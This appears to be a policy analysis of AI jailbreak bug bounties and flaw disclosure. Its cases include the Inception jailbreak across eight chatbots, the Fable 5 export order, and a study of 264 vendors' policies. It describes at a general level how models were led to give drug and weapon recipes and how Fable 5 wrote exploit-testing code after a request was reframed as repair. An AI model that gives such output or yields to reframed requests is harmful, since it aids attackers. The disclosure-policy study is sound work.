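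OpenAI's earlier biology rounds were just as strict, with a non-disclosure agreement that covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. The permanent program also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

Google takes the opposite position, which Brown and Jaycox summed up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google asks for reasonable notice before publication, and a finder who does not give it time to fix the flaw loses the reward. It does not otherwise try to control what people publish or how, and its staff comment on drafts when researchers share them.

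There is a good case for treating jailbreaks more cautiously than the flaws Google buys. Once a company fixes an ordinary software bug, publishing the details does little harm to customers who have installed the fix. A biology jailbreak that no longer works on Claude might still work on another company's model, or on Claude itself after slight changes. The risk of spreading a working method would be a stronger reason for the agreement than the one Anthropic gives, which is to protect the program's confidentiality.

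But that risk does not justify everything the agreement covers. Anthropic could let participants privately warn the developers of other vulnerable models, or let them publish that they broke a safeguard without explaining how. Either change would keep most of the protection. The current terms also let Anthropic withhold findings that are merely embarrassing, and the public cannot tell whether it does.

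### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose Dana discovers that her universal jailbreak for biology questions works on Claude, GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini. She hasn't told anyone about it or signed any agreements.

She could apply to Anthropic, citing her chemistry background and her evidence that the technique works. If accepted, she signs the agreement, receives the questions and tries them on the free copy of the model. Her jailbreak may fail on Anthropic's questions even if it worked perfectly on her own. If it succeeds and is new to the company, staff decide how much of the $35,000 to award her. She could instead use Anthropic's public form without joining the bounty program, but she should not expect any money.

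At OpenAI, she would submit a similar application and attempt the company's own biology challenge. She would earn $50,000 for succeeding completely and might earn a smaller award for coming close. If OpenAI rejected her application, she could try the Safety Bug Bounty, but she would have to persuade the company to make an exception to its ban on jailbreaks, and she would earn at most $7,500.

Google would not pay her for the jailbreak, but she could publish it. Google would still want her to report it first, but the only penalty it states for publishing early is the loss of a reward. Since she would not receive one anyway, Google has little leverage over her.

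| Where Dana reports | Most she could earn | Freedom to publish | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | None in the published terms |
| Anthropic's public form | No payment mentioned | No restriction mentioned | No award to dispute |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | $50,000 | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement | None in the announcement |
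| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Probably nothing, at most $7,500 | No rule in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| Google's AI program | Nothing | Yes, after reasonable notice | No award to dispute |

The first agreement Dana signs may prevent her from collecting $85,000 by selling the jailbreak to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside its program without consent, and submitting one to OpenAI is a disclosure. It is unclear whether the ban covers a technique she discovered before she joined, and a wrong guess could cost her $35,000.

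The order in which she acts therefore matters. If she warns Google and OpenAI before she applies to Anthropic, all three companies can start work on a fix. If she applies to Anthropic first, the other two may have to wait until Anthropic gives permission. The terms don't encourage the safer order, and she may worry that she will lose the reward for a "novel" jailbreak if she shares it more widely.

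A finder who thinks Anthropic's staff graded her work unfairly can complain to Anthropic, but she cannot easily get a second opinion, because the agreement stops her from showing the jailbreak to an independent expert or posting it online. Non-disclosure terms and company discretion over grading are each common in bounties, but together they leave a finder with very little leverage after she submits her work.

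### A critique from 2026

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, examined these programs in detail. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, written by early June 2026, welcomed the bounties but called them "too narrow in scope and ambition". Its evidence included OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which had rewarded only six flaws. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum.

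The essay dates that program to July 2025, but OpenAI launched it publicly on March 25, 2026. Six awards in about ten weeks is a much better record than six in nearly a year. However, some evidence suggests that the program was running before the launch. According to Quinn, it had made two awards averaging $500 within days of opening. If the minimum is $250, a later three-month average of $250 means that every award in those months was exactly $250, so at least one larger award must have come before the program was public. The essay may therefore be right about the start date, but a private trial with a few participants would naturally have produced few awards.

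The author thought OpenAI's systems were probably robust already, but also considered that few people might know about the program, or that OpenAI might be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. Another possible explanation is that the program excludes jailbreaks, the flaw amateurs are most likely to find. The essay points out that outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish what it has accepted or rejected. The complaint is fair, and OpenAI could easily address it. Google reported receiving more than 140 reports about generative AI in its first year, about one in six of which led to changes in its products. OpenAI could publish the same two figures without helping attackers.

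The essay also objects to OpenAI's rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time. The rule is narrower than this criticism suggests. According to OpenAI's announcement, it applies only to prompt injections that hijack an agent or leak data, and the essay also quotes OpenAI as accepting less reliable exploits if their impact is high and the researcher can show they were not a fluke. However, OpenAI has applied the rule to a flaw for which it makes little sense.

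An attacker can plant the same injection where thousands of agents will read it. If it works only 5% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, about 500 will follow it. An attacker can also try repeatedly against a single target. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% per attempt, twenty attempts give the attacker a 64% chance. The essay makes the same point about a terrorist group, which would need a jailbreak to work only once.

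The companies want flaws they can reproduce reliably because their staff have to confirm them. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that Anthropic would accept only repeatable ones. Brown and Jaycox explained that when a reported input does nothing, Google's staff cannot know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears once in a hundred tries. Closely related models can respond differently, and a flaw can vanish and return as the company adjusts a model. Even a clear video may not be enough to confirm a flaw. Staff would need to run an input about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred flaw.

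That would be tedious by hand but is easy to automate, at least when the test is a single prompt. OpenAI could ask researchers to report an attack's success rate and the number of trials, then check the claim and base the reward on the likely harm. A 50% threshold saves staff time, but it excludes less reliable attacks that a patient criminal would still use.

Some of the essay's other complaints are out of date or need qualifying. It criticized OpenAI's biology bounty for offering $25,000 on a single model for about three months, but OpenAI has since doubled the prize and made the program permanent. It also correctly noted that Anthropic's May 2025 bounty lasted only about a week, though Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty four days after the first one ended. The criticism of the non-disclosure agreements still applies to both companies.

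The essay proposes that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, advertise the bounties inside their chatbots, pay more for the most dangerous findings and reward almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm. It also suggests letting people without credentials qualify for the private programs by showing their skills in a test environment, and using language models to grade submissions to limit the cost.

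Publishing examples would take little work, but opening the programs to everyone could take a lot, as Google found with its bounty for open-source software. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities under that bounty after a surge of automated submissions. Many were invalid, and some described bugs that AI tools had invented. A public jailbreak bounty with a $50,000 prize would presumably attract even more invalid submissions. Automated grading might work better for jailbreaks than for software bugs, because a company can test each submitted prompt on its fixed questions and discard those that fail before anyone has to read them.

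## The Inception jailbreak report and how vendors treat outside findings

Dana's jailbreak worked on three companies' models. David Kuszmar found a real one, which he named Inception, that worked on eight companies' chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's. The CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon center that relays flaw reports to companies, made it public in April 2025 in a notice titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The notice also covered a jailbreak reported by Jacob Liddle that worked on all of these chatbots except Meta AI.

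The center published a statement from only one company, DeepSeek. In late 2026 Kuszmar tried Inception on Claude again and found that it still worked.

### How the companies answered

The center considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own. It worried more that almost identical wording worked on so many products, which suggested a shared weakness. An attacker could use the jailbreaks to get help with drugs, weapons, phishing emails or malware.

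The center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, which it listed as Grok's vendor, on April 8. Most had 50 days before publication, but X had only 17, so its silence counts for less. The center's list of vendors has no entry for Microsoft, although the notice names Copilot as affected.

DeepSeek replied after three weeks. It thanked the center and said its model had hallucinated, or made up, the "internal parameters" it had seemed to reveal. It considered the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. The center then recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, even though DeepSeek had not denied that the jailbreak worked. The company had objected to calling it a vulnerability, and the center's form apparently had no way to record that.

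The center recorded that it had received no statement from the other six companies, but elsewhere in the notice it reported that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It did not name those vendors, so anyone choosing a chatbot that spring could not tell which ones had become safer. Some companies may have described their fixes privately and declined to comment in public. Companies may also have replied after the center last revised the notice, four days after publishing it.

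### What the center could do without a legal duty

The center took the two finders' reports to seven companies, gave the flaws a public reference number and credited both men by name. It also published the notice without waiting for the missing statements, so a company could not keep the jailbreaks secret by ignoring the center's messages.

The center could not make companies reply, though. CISA sponsored the notice, but its directive requiring federal agencies to set target times for acknowledging reports and fixing flaws does not bind AI companies. No comparable US rule applied to the companies that received Kuszmar's report. The center could pressure them mainly through embarrassment, and few customers are likely to read a vulnerability notice to see which companies sent no statement.

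The center also could not easily check whether a fix had worked. Companies usually fix ordinary software by releasing a numbered version that researchers can install and test, but a chatbot runs on its maker's servers, and the maker can change it without telling anyone. A new model may also bring back a flaw that the company had blocked in the old one, so someone would have to test each new model to be sure that Inception was gone, and nobody was responsible for doing so.

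### The retest in 2026

Kuszmar (2026) wrote about his work in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a July article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He described several methods that worked on nearly all the major language models. He called for companies to slow deployment and be more transparent, and for large-scale safety research before society depends more on these systems.

The Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Kuszmar and colleagues at the center had found seven jailbreaks. Models had given them detailed recipes for Molotov cocktails, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the seven worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

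A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026, Kuszmar tried Inception on Claude again with the same prompts, and it worked. About 20 months had passed since the center first notified the company. Kuszmar says Anthropic did not answer his reports, and the company does not appear to have responded publicly to his account.

Anthropic may have blocked the prompts in 2025 and lost the block when it changed models. It may also have closed the reports without fixing anything, or decided that Claude's answers were not dangerous enough to matter. It defines jailbreaks strictly. When another researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. A Molotov cocktail recipe would probably not meet that standard, because anyone can find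 one online. Advice on enriching uranium might, depending on how detailed it was. But if Anthropic thought that Inception was too minor to fix, it was misleading to tell the finder that the reports were "resolved".

The evidence for the retest is thin, because it consists only of Kuszmar's account of his own test, and chatbots can answer the same prompt differently on different days. Anthropic could settle most of the uncertainty by explaining what it meant by "resolved". The present rules do not require it to, and Kuszmar has no one to appeal to.

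### The published policies of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws, which gives a broader view of the industry than one unhappy finder's experience. The companies come from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. The sample includes makers of large models, of applications built on them and of tools for training them, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

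The team looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policies, some only a contact address with a few lines of text. The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no way for outsiders to report a flaw, although two of these may have gone out of business.

By comparison, 72% of the hundred largest US companies have a bug bounty, according to earlier research that the team cites. The true gap is probably wider, because the 64% of AI vendors counted as having a policy include those that offer only an email address. The team says the gap exists because many AI vendors are young and put growth first.

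Of the companies, 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team divided these policies into 422 excerpts and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently sorted 100 of the excerpts and agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of them then sorted the rest. The team also used archived web pages to trace 205 changes to how the companies treated AI flaws, and found the earliest mention in 2018.

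The policies were much more welcoming to some kinds of flaw than to others:

| Kind of flaw | Share of policies that accepted it |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorized access to data | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
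| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

The percentages for jailbreaks and other AI flaws describe a small group, since most policies did not mention AI. At most 48 companies took a position on jailbreaks, and 27% of 48 is 13, so fewer than one in twenty of the 264 vendors expressly accepted the kind of flaw that Kuszmar found. The study predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, but that program also excludes jailbreaks.

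### Why jailbreaks fare worst among attacks

The quotation in the study's title suggests one reason for excluding jailbreaks. If abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", a vendor can regard a harmful answer as an unavoidable result of selling a product that writes whatever people ask for, rather than as a defect to fix. Google gives similar reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty.

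This argument would also exclude prompt injection, which works because language models read instructions and other text in the same way. Nobody has a complete fix for that either, but 71% of the policies accepted it. A better explanation may be that a prompt injection usually harms the vendor's own customer, while a jailbreak mostly endangers people who have never dealt with the company.

Piao and colleagues describe a broader disagreement about whether AI flaws need their own rules. Some argue that they do, because the flaws exploit patterns a model learned from data rather than instructions a programmer wrote. Others argue that only the result matters, so if a command leaks private data, the vendor has a security flaw whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model.

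A policy that focuses on results does not always need to mention AI. If it already covers any unauthorized access to data, it does not need to add that this includes access through a chatbot. But such a policy leaves out jailbreaks, because a jailbreak need not expose anyone's data or damage any system. Unless a vendor mentions jailbreaks, a finder like Dana has little reason to expect her report to be in scope.

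### Three types of vendor

The team sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors, typically companies that make their own models, explained which AI reports they would and would not accept. Another 115 were "silent", meaning they accepted reports of flaws but didn't mention AI. Many of these sold applications built on generative models. The remaining 103, including many data science companies, were "restrictive".

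The label "restrictive" can mislead, because 96 of the 103 vendors the team put in that category had no reporting channel. Only about seven had a channel and rejected AI reports. "Proactive" can mislead too, since a company could earn that label by clearly stating that it did not want to hear about jailbreaks.

The silent companies are probably the easiest to improve. They already have staff who receive reports, so they would mainly need to decide which AI flaws they want reported and say so. Some could adopt the policy of the company whose model they use, although different people may need to fix flaws in the model and flaws in the application.

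### The comparison with incidents and research

The team also asked whether vendors were looking for the problems people encounter. They took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that journalists, researchers and users contribute to, and linked 320 of them to the vendors in their sample. They compared these incidents and 260 academic articles with the policies.

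Most of the public incidents concerned content, such as misinformation or discriminatory answers, but vendors and academics paid more attention to technical attacks. Vendors also tended to address AI flaws in their policies only after researchers had written about them and incidents had occurred.

The mismatch is probably real, but the database may exaggerate it. A journalist can see an offensive answer, while a company that loses data through a prompt injection may keep quiet or never notice. The researchers drew their academic articles from computer security conferences, which favor technical attacks. Some of the missing problems also might not belong in a policy on security flaws. Discrimination in a hiring tool, for instance, may need a complaints process more than a bug report.

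### What policies do not show about conduct

A published policy describes what a company says it will accept, but not how quickly anyone answers, how many reports staff reject or whether a fix lasts. The Inception case shows how much a company's conduct can differ from its policy. The Future of Life Institute found no bounty at DeepSeek in 2025, yet DeepSeek was the only company whose reply the center published. Anthropic has a form for jailbreak reports and pays for some of them, but Kuszmar says the company ignored him.

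Other evidence of how vendors treat outside findings is scattered. Piao and colleagues recount an earlier case in which Boucher and others warned several commercial providers that hidden characters in text could disrupt their language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time. Studies of bug hunters have repeatedly found the same frustrations with slow replies, arguments over severity and too little feedback.

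A more recent case involves ordinary security flaws, which nearly all the policies allow researchers to report. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. The firm bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services, but did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Alt Security said that the five flaws it had identified publicly had fixes, but that many of the dozens it had disclosed privately did not yet have them.

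Researchers who follow coordinated disclosure often wait for a fix before they publish, so this pattern is not enough to show that publicity gets flaws fixed. The case does show that a flaw can be squarely within the usual scope and still go unrepaired, at least for a while.

All of this evidence is skewed toward complaints. A finder who gets a prompt reply and a fix has little reason to call a reporter, so stories like Kuszmar's may be unrepresentative. But finders who have signed non-disclosure agreements may be unable to complain at all. Researchers could get better evidence by reporting comparable flaws to a large sample of vendors, timing the replies and checking six months later whether the flaws were fixed. Vendors could also publish their response times. Federal agencies already have to report some of theirs to CISA.

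### One report for many companies

Most proposed reforms aim to make reports clearer and easier to send. Piao and colleagues cite calls for standardized reports, legal protection for finders, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. Longpre and others had argued in a 2025 paper that AI flaw reporting was not streamlined or interoperable, so a report written for one company was of little use in reporting to another.

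The FLARE-AI form is an attempt to fix this. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the CERT Coordination Center, and asked security researchers to test early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Finders wanted a short form, but recipients wanted detail. Developers needed to know which version of a model the finder had used, where the finder was, and whether the finder had reached it through a website, another company's product or an API. Most existing forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

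FLARE-AI deals with this by having the finder first state what kind of problem she has, then showing only the questions that apply. Six questions are compulsory, and the full form has 17 to 30. The other forms the team examined had between seven and 53. The finder can download the finished report and handle it herself, or send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. The form accepts any kind of flaw or incident, including jailbreaks.

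By the team's count, FLARE-AI collects more kinds of useful information than any of the twelve existing channels. That count is limited evidence of FLARE-AI's value, because the team chose the criteria and then designed a form to meet them. A fairer test would be whether companies fix flaws faster when they receive FLARE-AI reports.

The form also makes it easier to send bad reports. Automated submissions have already overwhelmed Google's open-source bounty, and a tool that sends one report to ten companies could give ten teams the same invalid claim to check. Better-organized reports should take less time to reject, but if AI tools can fill in the form, the time saved may not make up for the extra reports.

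FLARE-AI would have helped Kuszmar get his report to companies, but the center had already sent it to seven. He needed them to reply, repair the flaw and check that it stayed repaired, and a better form cannot make them do that. FLARE-AI might have avoided the confusion over DeepSeek, since a form that asks about flaws in general doesn't require the company to agree that a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

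### When evaluators set their own rules

Organizations that test AI systems can also decide for themselves how long to wait before publishing. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adopted a written *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, Transluce normally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer first, but it may publish behavioral flaws without warning.

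Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users can cause concrete harm with it in the near future, and a specific technical fix exists. It includes the most serious failures of safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. After notifying the developer, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days before publishing, though it may agree to a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw, which Anthropic's bounty terms would forbid without permission.

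Behavioral flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. This distinction is sensible because publishing a finding that a chatbot encourages delusions helps customers choose a safer product and is of very little use to criminals.

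The condition that a fix must exist is hard to apply to universal jailbreaks, because a developer can often block a particular jailbreak but may be unable to repair the weakness behind it. A strict reading would exclude some of the flaws that Transluce names as examples. It would be clearer to drop the condition for jailbreaks and base the decision on how much an attacker would gain from early publication.

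Transluce also gives developers a reason to treat finders well. It may withhold advance notice from a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This could harm users, because a flaw would become public before the developer had a chance to fix it. Transluce limits this risk with a separate exception that lets it withhold details likely to do more harm than good.

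Transluce's freedom to publish still depends partly on the developers. An evaluator sometimes needs special access to a model, and the developer may require a non-disclosure agreement in return. Transluce acknowledges that such an agreement may prevent it from following its policy, and promises only to keep to the policy's spirit as far as the contract allows.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for independent testing, requires evaluators that meet its standard to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. More than a third of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' study had not voluntarily made the same commitment.

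A publication deadline works best before the finder publishes, because the developer still has a reason to reply and finish a fix. Inception had been public for 19 months when Kuszmar tested Claude again in November 2026, so he could no longer offer Anthropic the chance to fix it before anyone else knew.

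## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the export order of June 2026

Kuszmar says Anthropic never answered his reports. In June 2026 a different finding about a Claude model reached the US government within three days of the model's release, and the government's response led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for everyone. The people who made the finding worked at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

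### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get it.

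On Friday, June 12, US officials phoned Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said the officials gave no details on the first call and only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was testing his access to Fable 5 every minute, lost it at 9:59 that evening.

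Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he explained that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

### What each side had seen

The most detailed public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took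 several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass of the safeguards, because repairing code and testing the repair is ordinary defensive work.

Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said the government itself had provided only "verbal evidence" and described the flaws Fable 5 had found as minor, already known and within reach of other public models. On June 30 Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

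Administration officials described the jailbreak as much more serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. In these accounts, officials did not explain what evidence they had examined or whether anyone in government had reproduced the result.

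Moussouris goes a little too far when she says there was no bypass. Fable 5 refused a request when it was described one way and did much of the same work when it was described another way, and Anthropic called the technique a bypass. A script that tests a patch may also show an attacker how to exploit an unpatched system. In July, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block, although it classed fixing simple or known flaws as benign.

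The comparison with other models is still strong evidence that the finding gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic ran that comparison and had an interest in the result, but others could repeat it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organized against the order. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the report, so their signatures are better evidence of how much defenders value these tools than of how serious the finding was.

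Anthropic chose Moussouris, so her account calls for some caution. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Axios reported that the administration called her a "radical Democrat", but that does not rebut her technical argument. More importantly, she read only one paper, so her account would not cover anything more dangerous that the five other companies might have found. However, Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

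### Whose rules applied

Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon's researchers would have told Anthropic first. No public account mentions a statute or contract that required Amazon to do this, or to tell the government anything, though the two companies' private agreements may have covered the question. It is also unclear who started the conversation with the government. Axios reported a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, while *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes a statement from Amazon that it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" about security risks.

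The government had no office for receiving jailbreak reports. An executive order of June 2 had given agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and almost three weeks remained when Commerce acted. Axios expected the clearinghouse to handle jailbreaks too, but the order mentions only flaws in software. Moussouris wrote about the clearinghouse's launch in July as Gold Eagle. In June, a finder's influence mattered more than any procedure. Without the Amazon chief executive's ability to call the administration, Dana would have had to fill in a form.

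No rule set out how to judge the severity of the finding. Officials and Anthropic reached different conclusions, and neither had to wait for an independent test. The outcome looks inconsistent with the government's treatment of other jailbreaks. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours that April. Commerce issued no similar order against GPT-5.5, although OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak before most people could use it. The institute had also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's published documentation.

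No statute was important until the Commerce Department decided to act. Export law let the department inform Anthropic by confidential letter, without first giving public notice. The letter did not specify the government's security concern, so Anthropic had to work out which finding to fix.

Each party then decided for itself what to publish. Anthropic announced the order and described the finding in general terms. Amazon declined to discuss the details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter, but the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16. For the first few days, customers learned about the jailbreak mainly from Anthropic, which had the most to gain by calling it minor, and from officials defending a drastic decision.

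### Is using a chatbot an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Commerce regularly uses these letters to stop semiconductor sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

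The letter cited two provisions. The first regulates military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits the order poorly, because the order also covered Canadians and Swedes. Commerce also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence use it wanted to prevent. The second provision, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

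A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable 5. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if it is a "release" of the technology. Fable 5's users receive answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology was not a release. Tech Policy Press observed that the weights of such models never leave US territory, so only access to the models' abilities crosses the border.

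Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review found this unpersuasive. The rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. But the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

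Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, at least on its face. He also pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered it. The vote is fairly good evidence that many legislators doubted existing law was enough. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out, which left the courts a week to rule before Commerce lifted the controls.

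Some critics suspected that the legal argument was a pretext. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were driving the order, according to CyberScoop. Kahn also quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. The administration's hostility toward Anthropic may explain the speed of the order, but it can't explain everything, because OpenAI soon faced restrictions too.

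### Voluntary testing and the threat behind it

The executive order of June 2, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for government access to new models before their release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, some of whom the government and the developer would choose together. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing.

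Commerce acted against Fable 5 under export law rather than the framework, which was not yet due. But several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic to treat the release as the first test of the executive order.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system in practice, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed on June 26 that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

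The legal objection to this view is that a president cannot create a licensing system without a statute. Just Security argued that courts would immediately frustrate any attempt. That is probably right about a formal license, but it is little help to a company whose product the government can remove within hours. A developer may prefer accepting an informal request to spending months in court while its customers leave.

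The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence of licensing than the Fable 5 case. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards and did not stop the launch, so its later order was closer to a product recall. With GPT-5.6, officials influenced who could have the model before it came out. Neither case offered the advantages of ordinary licensing, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

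This uncertainty could also discourage companies from disclosing safety findings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Ma's article that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. A company that expects to lose a product over a minor jailbreak has a strong reason not to disclose the next one. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to write the rules, and several bills now propose them.

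### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to screen for the behavior in the Amazon report, and says it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

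The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defense, and after Fable 5 returned she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails". She was right about that effect, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique. Since other models could already find the same flaws, the fix may have hurt defenders more than attackers.

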